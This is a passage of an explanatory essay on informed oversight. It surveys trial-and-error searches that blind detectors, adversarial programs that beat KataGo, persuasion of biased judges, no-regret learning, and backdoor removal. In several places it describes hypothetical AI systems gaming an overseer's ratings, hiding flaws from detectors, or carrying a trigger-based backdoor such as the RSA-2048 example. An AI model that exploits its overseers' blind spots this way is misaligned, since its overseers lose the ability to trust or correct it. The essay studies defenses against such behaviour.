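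The reasoner may not need an explanation of why a particular wording sways her. As with the designs tested on a copy of her, she has to stay better informed than the whole search, and the search keeps a log of her ratings. If every version describes the same design and her ratings range from 2 to 9, most of the ratings must be wrong. The log therefore shows that the wording affects her judgment, even if nobody knows why.

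But this works only because the program changed the wording and not the design. If it had also changed the design, a high rating could mean either that the new design was safer or that its flaw was harder for her to see, and the log would be the same in both cases.

### The misled detector

In the online discussion of informed oversight, a commenter described a search with this problem. Someone has an imperfect detector of attacks on a computer network and tries many ways of protecting the network. One method happens to mislead the detector, so it reports no attack while one is under way. He concludes that the method worked and uses it much more.

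This differs from Christiano's example of an agent that changes a setting because it has learned that the setting stops the logging. Here nobody is trying to hide an attack, and the search's only information about attacks comes from the detector. The log records a method as a success whether it blocks attackers or hides them.

A larger search can make this worse. Suppose one method in 100 stops most attacks, so the detector reports 95 quiet days out of 100, and one in 10,000 blinds the detector, so it reports 100 quiet days. If he tries 100 methods at random and keeps the one with the most quiet days, the chance that he has tried one that blinds the detector is about 1%. If he tries 10,000, the chance is about 63%, and if he tries 100,000, it is nearly 100%. Once he tries such a method, he will keep it, because it scores higher than real protection.

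A reasoner who knew these figures could allow for them. If she heard that the winning method from a very large search had a perfect score, she would conclude that it had probably blinded the detector, even if she didn't know how. But the figures aren't in the log. If she and the judge are unaware that anything can blind the detector, and the search has no information about it either, she can trust the winning method and still dominate the search, because the judge will trust it too.

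The same commenter had asked whether an overseer would face this danger if it chose its own actions instead of rating an agent's. Christiano replied that it generally wouldn't, because someone who makes sophisticated decisions understands why they work. He allowed two exceptions, actions found by luck and actions found by a really powerful search, and said such searches are dangerous for the same reason. This seems right, since the man with the detector was fooled by a search he ran himself, with no adversary involved.

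A careful reasoner could avoid trial-and-error searches, but he would lose the methods that work for reasons nobody has found. Christiano thinks a reasoner can't simply stop inferring that an action will turn out well because similar actions have in the past. Christiano accepts that this inference brings back the risk of manipulation, even for an agent that is rewarded only for actions whose good results its overseer can foresee.

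### Training as a search

Training an AI system is usually a search by trial and error too. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a program repeatedly makes small changes to a system's parameters in whatever direction improves the system's score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR.AI, considers training in which a second AI system, the "helper", provides the score. If the helper sometimes gives high scores to bad outputs, training will tend to produce a system that gives those outputs. According to the article, the adversary in this case might be only "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD".

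People can correct the helper when they notice its mistakes, but according to the article, training may find new mistakes faster than people can correct them. A commenter doubted that this is a serious problem, arguing that training on human feedback already tolerates such mistakes well and that a helper with more weaknesses just needs more frequent corrections. The reply mostly agreed about the simplest kind of training, where the worst outcome is probably a system that moves from one mistake to the next and is never useful. But according to the reply, corrections stop working when the outputs are too complicated for a person to judge.

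If the engineer approves a bad design and someone breaks into the machine the next week, she can lower her rating, and the search will drop that trick. But if nobody discovers the break-in, the high rating stands and the search will use the trick again.

### Tricks without beliefs

Hubinger's lookup table also contains tricks but no beliefs. It stores what a deceptive planner would do in every situation. The reply was that A must dominate the process that produced the table. Suppose one entry gives the average attack time whenever the engineer asks how secure a design is. She can't tell from this entry alone whether its author was careless or dishonest, but she could tell from the planner's reasoning. Hubinger suggested that a definition of universality could handle the problem by ascribing beliefs to a system based on the beliefs of the systems that helped create it.

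This answer depends on what the process contains. If a planner filled in the table, A can match the planner's beliefs. If a blind search did, A may have only a list of scores to match, which is useful only if the scores reflect what happened.

The AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048 does not yet contain a prediction that it will misbehave. Nobody has factored the number, so the factors never came up in training, and the system would get exactly the same scores as one that always behaves well. A could know everything in the training record and still find no sign that the factors would trigger misbehavior.

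The rule doesn't improve the system's score, so a blind search wouldn't favor it and would be unlikely to produce it by chance. The rule would be more likely to appear if some part of the process planned to misbehave later and chose the factors as a signal that training was over. The process would then contain a belief about the trick, and a reasoner that dominated the process would know about it.

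In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah considers using a second system to search for such rules. He thinks it would be hard to guarantee that training against whatever the second system finds removes every weakness. But it needs to find only the situations in which the first system is maliciously working against people, and these might be easier to identify because they form a more natural category. He regards this as an empirical question, and adds that even success in every case we see wouldn't rule out a problem that appears only later, as in the RSA-2048 example.

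### Programs that beat a much better player

Researchers have used the board game Go to test how well skill protects against tricks found by trial and error. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

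They trained an opposing program, the *adversary*, as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network, played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't see the parameters inside.
3. It began with weak early versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched further.

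The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it couldn't pass too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

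Repeating the training against the modified KataGo produced a new adversary that used a different trick. The adversary builds a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

This *cyclic* adversary also beat the original KataGo, which it had not trained against. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

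| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also looked at ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

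The adversary itself plays Go poorly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and in over 2,300 online games against the public it ranked at about the level of a beginner. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

Stronger versions of KataGo were sometimes easier to exploit. Partway through its training, the adversary was consistently beating strong versions playing without search, but it had begun to lose more often to a much weaker early version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak version also failed to detect the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

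People can use the cyclic trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start. He then beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs. So people could understand and explain the trick, although the search that found it was designed only to win games.

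### How the defenses fared

In December 2022 KataGo's creator, David Wu, began adding positions from the cyclic attack to about 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo using only 32 visits. But after more training against the improved versions, the adversary, still using a form of the cyclic attack, won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

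Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was Wu's training on selected positions, which he had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

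They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the highest win rates they list at three levels of search. Different columns may refer to different adversaries, and a dash means they list no figure.

| Defense | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, to December 2023 | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| Selected positions, to May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% |
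| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 91% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | – | 78% |

Most of these adversaries used new versions of the cyclic trick. The exception, which produced the 91% in the first row, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the forbidden moves.

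The nine rounds of training also weakened the defended program, which lost 66% of its games at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo it had started from. It was harder to exploit in some ways, since one new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But a person who knows the game can stop these attacks almost every time. They can stop the cyclic ones by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

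### Superior skill and dominance

KataGo was far better at Go than the adversary but did not epistemically dominate it. Wang and colleagues compared the two programs' predictions in 250 games that used the passing trick. After its last move, KataGo always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only three of the games, or 1.2%. Shortly before the end, the adversary put its own chance at 98.6% on average, and it won 98.8% of the games. A judge who knew this record and heard both predictions would believe the adversary's.

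The experiments therefore show that superior skill doesn't prevent exploitation, but they leave open whether dominance does. They also show that trial and error can produce beliefs. The adversary learned to predict who would win, although nobody told it that KataGo would pass too early and it may contain nothing we could call an explanation. If KataGo had made the same predictions, they would have indicated that something was wrong. The cyclic adversary's predictions were less confident, so they would have given a weaker warning.

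KataGo was also at a disadvantage in these games because the adversary had access to its network, while KataGo had no access to the adversary's and looked ahead as if it were playing against itself. Christiano's practical version of universality would remove this disadvantage by giving A the computation C as a hint. With the adversary's network, KataGo could have predicted the adversary's moves and read its estimate of who was winning. This would have taken little extra computation, because the adversary's small network needs about one-fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

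Some results suggest that such a hint would help. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes much less computation than finding it. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenses. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against, but it rarely won every game, even though the adversary played badly. So practice against an adversary, at least in the amounts they tried, was not enough to make KataGo dominant.

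The new adversaries succeeded because they trained against a KataGo that had stopped learning. A reasoner with ascription universality would receive each new adversary as a hint before having to judge it. Neither group tested this, so their results don't show that a hint would be enough, but they do suggest that a hint about an old adversary helps little against a new one. If developers finish training an overseer and then train another system against it for months, the overseer will be in the same position as KataGo.

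Go is also an unusually easy case because anyone can count the points when a game ends. The adversary's training recorded who won, and KataGo could learn from its losses. The search for ways to protect a network recorded only what the detector reported. A reasoner given the entire search as a hint would know how often the detector had raised no alarm, but she would need other evidence to find out whether anyone had broken in.

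## Protection that does not need understanding

A reasoner can understand a manipulation completely and still do what the manipulator wants, or never notice it and still escape harm. The outcome depends largely on how she turns evidence into beliefs and decisions, and on what the manipulator stands to gain.

### A judge who knows the whole strategy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full result.

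If he doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt for three innocent defendants in seven. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
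| **Guilty (30)** | 30 | 0 |
| **Innocent (70)** | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants in the first column are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. This knowledge doesn't help her, because once she has the report, convicting is as likely to be right as acquitting.

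She is right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. She would also be right about 70 if she ignored the reports and acquitted everyone. So the prosecutor has doubled his convictions without making her less accurate than she would be alone. A thorough investigation, however, would have made her right every time.

The prosecutor never knows more about a defendant's guilt than the judge does, so an outside observer would have no reason to trust his opinion over hers. The judge can therefore have epistemic dominance even if the prosecutor influences her a great deal. But a judge who updates correctly can't do worse on average by reading the reports than by ignoring them. This depends on the prosecutor reporting everything. If he could run five investigations and hide four, she would have to allow for the hidden ones.

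### Judges who update wrongly

If the judge updates correctly, her average belief after the report must equal her belief before it. Here she is at 50% for 60 defendants and at 0% for the other 40, which averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only constraint, since for any set of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it. This constraint limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions, because if more than 60 defendants reached 50%, the average would be above 30%.

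A stricter standard would lower that limit. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions, 30 of them correct, and the judge would be right about 97 defendants. But the judge would have to stick to this standard even when a report made guilt 80% likely, and the prosecutor would have to believe she would.

The constraint fails when the judge updates her beliefs incorrectly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) studies how such mistakes change the best way to persuade someone and when persuasion harms her. Suppose the judge's belief moves twice as far from 30% as the evidence justifies. A report that should raise it to 40% raises it to 50%, and she convicts. The prosecutor can then choose an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 45 innocent ones. She convicts 75 people and is right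 about only 55 defendants, so she would do better to ignore him. This can happen even if she knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

If her belief moves only half as far as it should, she won't convict until the evidence justifies a 70% belief in guilt. The prosecutor can then get about 43 convictions, and she judges about 87 defendants correctly. Underreacting helps her here because it has the same effect as a stricter standard for conviction.

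Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, find a similar difference when an exploiter offers someone bets. He knows how she updates her beliefs but not what evidence she has just seen. He can make her expected loss as large as he likes if she overreacts to evidence, but she can't lose on average if she underreacts.

For example, suppose a bridge has an even chance of being safe, and a test should move an engineer's belief to 80% or 20%. If she overreacts, she goes to 90% or 10%. When the test suggests the bridge is safe, the exploiter offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if it is safe and pays $6 if it isn't. She expects to gain 30 cents but loses 40 cents on average, and the exploiter can multiply the stakes by a million.

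If she underreacts to the test, her estimate that the bridge is safe moves to 70% or 30%. He might offer her a bet that pays her $3 if the bridge is safe and costs her $1 if it isn't. After a bad test she accepts and loses 20 cents on average. But she also accepts after a good test and gains $2.20 on average, and he can't withhold the offer then because he doesn't know the result. If he could see the result, he could exploit her too.

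Underreaction is also less safe when the exploiter controls the evidence over time. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that a sender gains nothing by persuading in several steps when both sides update correctly. But *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that the sender can gain from using several steps if the receiver underreacts.

The prosecutor may not need to know the judge's bias in advance either. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who doesn't know how far the receiver underreacts and sees only her decisions. The prosecutor would begin with an investigation strong enough to convince a very skeptical judge, then weaken it in steps. As long as she keeps convicting, he loses little. When she first acquits despite a report of guilt, he would return to the last version that worked and continue in much smaller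 steps.

His total loss over T trials, measured against a prosecutor who knew her bias from the start, grows only like log log T. In base 2, log log T is about 3.3 for a thousand trials and 4.3 for a million. Keeping a bias secret is therefore poor protection against someone who can watch many decisions.

### Learners that an adversary can't lead

In some repeated games, a player can protect herself without knowing anything about her opponent's plans. This player, the *learner*, chooses each move using the results of past rounds. Her opponent, the *optimizer*, knows how she learns and uses that knowledge to plan ahead. His *Stackelberg value* is the most he could earn per round by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of moves, if she played her best reply to it.

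A learner has *no regret* if, in the long run, her average payoff is at least about as good as that of the best single move in hindsight. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that, under mild assumptions, the optimizer can earn at least about his Stackelberg value against any such learner. Against some of them he can earn much more. The following game is a version of their example, with the optimizer's payoff first in each cell:

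| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if he committed to playing Bottom more than half the time, she would play Middle and he would lose 2 per round. If he committed to playing Bottom half the time or less, he would average at most 0 per round when she played Right. His Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

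Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the move that would have earned her the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, after which Left would have earned her 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. Then he switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 more rounds its total is 0 and she moves to Right. Middle is her best reply to Bottom, but its total is still −450 and doesn't catch up with Right's until the game ends. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

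The learner's total is 0, and no single move would have earned her more, so she has no regret even though he has exploited her. Deng and colleagues prove that this plan works against any *mean-based* learner, one that rarely plays a move whose past total is clearly worse than another's. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based.

*Swap regret*, a stricter measure, is what the learner would have gained by replacing each move, wherever she played it, with some other move. If she had played Middle every time she played Right, she would have earned 450 more. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each move she plays. Soon after starting to play Right, such a learner would see that Middle had been better in all of those rounds and switch.

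Against a learner with no swap regret, the optimizer can't earn more than his Stackelberg value per round in the long run. To see why, take the rounds in which she played Right and count how often he played each move. Right must be close to her best reply to that mix, or she would have swap regret. He could have committed to the same mix from the start, so it can't earn him more than about his Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to Left and Middle.

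The learner only needs to know how well her own moves would have done. She doesn't need to know what the optimizer wants, or even that he is modeling her. Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that any learner without it can lose to an optimizer in some game.

This protection falls short of dominance. Just before round 501, the optimizer knows that he is about to switch and the learner doesn't, so anyone who heard both predictions would believe the optimizer's. But he can't gain from this advantage for long.

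### What the guarantee leaves out

The Stackelberg value may itself be bad for the learner. For example, the prosecutor gets his 60 convictions by committing to an investigation, to which the judge gives her best reply. Having no swap regret wouldn't help her reduce that number.

This guarantee, like those for calibrated forecasts and logical inductors, concerns long-run averages. Hartline gives a game in which the optimizer earns 1 if he plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns 0.01 if he plays Up and she plays Right. All other payoffs are 0. His Stackelberg value is 0, but if she tolerates an average regret of 0.005, he can earn 0.5 per round. To keep his earnings below 0.1 per round, she has to get her average regret below 0.001. If it falls like 1/√n after n rounds, this takes a million rounds.

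The learner must also find out how her choices turned out, so the guarantee doesn't cover a break-in that nobody discovers.

More complicated games need other conditions. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) considers two-player games with private information or several moves in sequence. It defines *profile swap regret* and proves that keeping this regret low is necessary and sufficient for protection in these games. Calculating it from a record of play can be intractable, but the paper gives an efficient algorithm that keeps it low. Against this algorithm, the optimizer's total gain above his Stackelberg value grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

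A learner with a limited budget must also decide when to spend it. An engineer with 100 hours for audits, for example, can use them now or save them for later designs. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), no such learner can guarantee low swap regret, but there is still an algorithm that gives the optimizer no lasting advantage.

Protecting each member of a group doesn't necessarily protect the group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an optimizer may still manipulate several independent learners who each have no swap regret. If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as one learner. Otherwise they can use algorithms that protect them jointly, but these have to find a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would change alone) in every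 round. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can provide both joint protection and no regret in general, unless a standard assumption about computational difficulty is false. This could matter for a committee whose members vote separately.

Protection may also reduce the learner's reward. When the other player is learning too, her moves affect what he does later, and *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) finds that insisting on no swap regret can leave her worse off than a weaker standard would.

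### Restricting what reaches the reasoner

A company could also protect the engineer by controlling what she reads. Suppose the adviser may submit only a form with 12 yes-or-no questions. There are 4,096 ways to fill it in, so at ten forms a day the company could test her on all of them in a little over a year and correct any unreliable rating. The adviser could then no longer exploit how she reads his reports, and nobody would need to know why she had made mistakes.

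But she would also lose whatever the form leaves out. If it has no question about the fastest attack, a design with a backdoor may produce the same answers as a safe one. The adviser knows the difference and she doesn't, so she no longer dominates him. A form with 300 questions could give her more information, but there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to fill it in, far too many to test.

*Security amplification* aims to keep the information while making harmful inputs harder to find. It measures security by how much work an attacker needs to find an input that makes the reasoner behave badly. This is more useful than counting such inputs, because a rare one is still dangerous if it is easy to find. The goal is a procedure that multiplies the attacker's work each time someone applies it. If an attack takes one day to find and each step makes the search ten times longer, six steps raise the search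 time to a million days, compared with seven days if each step only added one.

One such procedure gives each copy of a person only a small piece of the input. Suppose a certain phrase makes the engineer approve anything. Different copies of her would read different words, and other copies would work out the meaning by asking them questions. To exploit the phrase, the adviser would have to get the copies to reassemble it themselves, which is harder if the copies choose their wording partly at random. The procedure could protect her even if nobody discovered the phrase.

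This procedure can't work on its own. It also can't easily remove a flaw that fits inside one piece, such as the engineer's habit of treating an average as a minimum. An argument that still seems convincing after copies check each step, and other copies check their checking, is also difficult because it might be a very good trick or it might be right.

If the procedure worked, it could remove distortions from a reasoner's estimates and so help her dominate an adviser. But splitting the input would have to preserve all the useful information in it, and she would still need access to whatever the adviser knows but leaves out.

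### Penalties for tricks that usually go unnoticed

An overseer who rarely catches an agent cheating can still make cheating unprofitable. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes making the penalty larger as the chance of detection gets smaller, an idea he traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If an agent gains g when it gets away with cheating and pays a penalty F when caught, and the chance of detection is p, its average payoff from cheating is

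(1 − p) × g − p × F

If the gain g from undetected cheating is 1 and the chance p of catching it is 1%, cheating loses money on average only if the penalty F is above 99. An overseer could reach a 1% chance of catching plagiarism by comparing a novel with 100,000 books picked at random from ten million. If it checked only one book, the penalty would have to be nearly ten million.

The overseer has to know the chance of detection, or at least a lower bound on it. If it sets the penalty at 100 because it thinks the chance is 1%, but the chance is really 0.1%, cheating is still worth about 0.9 on average.

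A large penalty also makes honest agents too cautious. Saunders imagines an agent choosing between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of accidentally copying something in either essay. Copying in the blog essay might have a 1% chance of being detected, so with a penalty of 100 the expected penalty is 0.005. The Shakespeare essay might resemble so many books that the chance of detection is 50%, which raises the expected penalty to 0.25. The agent may then write about the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer actions whose faults are hard to detect.

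Penalties work only on an agent that knows when it is breaking the rules and accounts for the average penalty. A trial-and-error search that tests each design once will incur no penalty for a trick 99 times out of 100, and may keep the trick. Penalties also do nothing if the overseer, like the engineer, can't recognize the trick even on inspection, because the chance of detection is then zero.

Even when the penalty works, the overseer doesn't learn which book the agent could have copied. The agent still knows more than the overseer, but has less reason to use that knowledge against the overseer.

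### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some programs contain backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect, but users may still be able to avoid their effects. Suppose a program is meant to multiply any number from 0 to 999,999 by a secret number k and return the last six digits. It is correct for every input except one, which its author chose as a trigger.

A user who wants the answer for x can pick a random number r and run the program on r and on the last six digits of x + r. She then subtracts the result for r from the other result, again keeping six digits (and adding a million if the difference is negative). This gives the right answer because

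k(x + r) − kr = kx

Each input on its own is random, so each run has only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger. The answer is therefore wrong with probability at most two in a million, even if x is the trigger. This holds however the author chooses the trigger, whereas defenses that compare a suspicious input with normal behavior depend on the trigger being random.

The method adds little computing time, since the user runs the program twice instead of once. Its main limitation is that it needs a function with the right mathematical structure. An engineer can't add a random number to a computer design, rate the result, and then subtract the rating of the random number. The method also restores only what the program does on nearly all inputs. If the program is wrong about a whole class of ordinary inputs, as the engineer is about designs with a long average attack time, it will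 often be wrong on random inputs too.

The user gets correct answers without learning whether a backdoor exists. She doesn't dominate the author, because he knows the trigger and she doesn't, but he can no longer gain anything by using it.

### Not searching for the highest rating

Another approach is to avoid building anything that looks for the reasoner's blind spots. A system that aims for the engineer's highest rating has a reason to find designs that fool her, and it will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. Making secure computers the goal instead removes that reason, even if the system often asks for her opinion.

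Making the engineer a better judge doesn't remove the conflict, because one part of the arrangement still works against the other. Judging a plan may be easier than producing one in most cases, but not when the plan is built around the way she judges.

The advice applies to the length of a search as well as its aim. In the earlier search for ways to protect a network, one method in 100 stopped most attacks, and one in 10,000 blinded the detector. The number of methods tried makes a large difference:

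| Methods tried | Chance of finding one that stops attacks | Chance of finding one that blinds the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A search of 100 methods will probably find one that gives real protection and is unlikely to find one that blinds the detector. But choosing how many methods to search requires some idea of how common each kind is, and a short search misses methods that only a longer one would find.

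Another compromise is to choose at random from the top-rated 1% of ordinary designs. This makes any design at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all ordinary designs. If one ordinary design in 10,000 fools the engineer into giving it a top rating, the chance of choosing such a design is therefore 1%. The company has to settle for designs no better than the best ordinary ones. It also needs a supply of ordinary designs, which a dishonest adviser won't provide.

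These limits reduce the danger without giving the engineer any of the adviser's knowledge. A system that really aimed for security would reduce the danger further, but nobody has a reliable way to build one. If developers train a system on the engineer's ratings, it may learn to aim only for her approval, and she couldn't detect this from a record of good designs. She wouldn't need to dominate a system that aimed for security to rely on it safely, but she would have to know its aim to know that she was safe.
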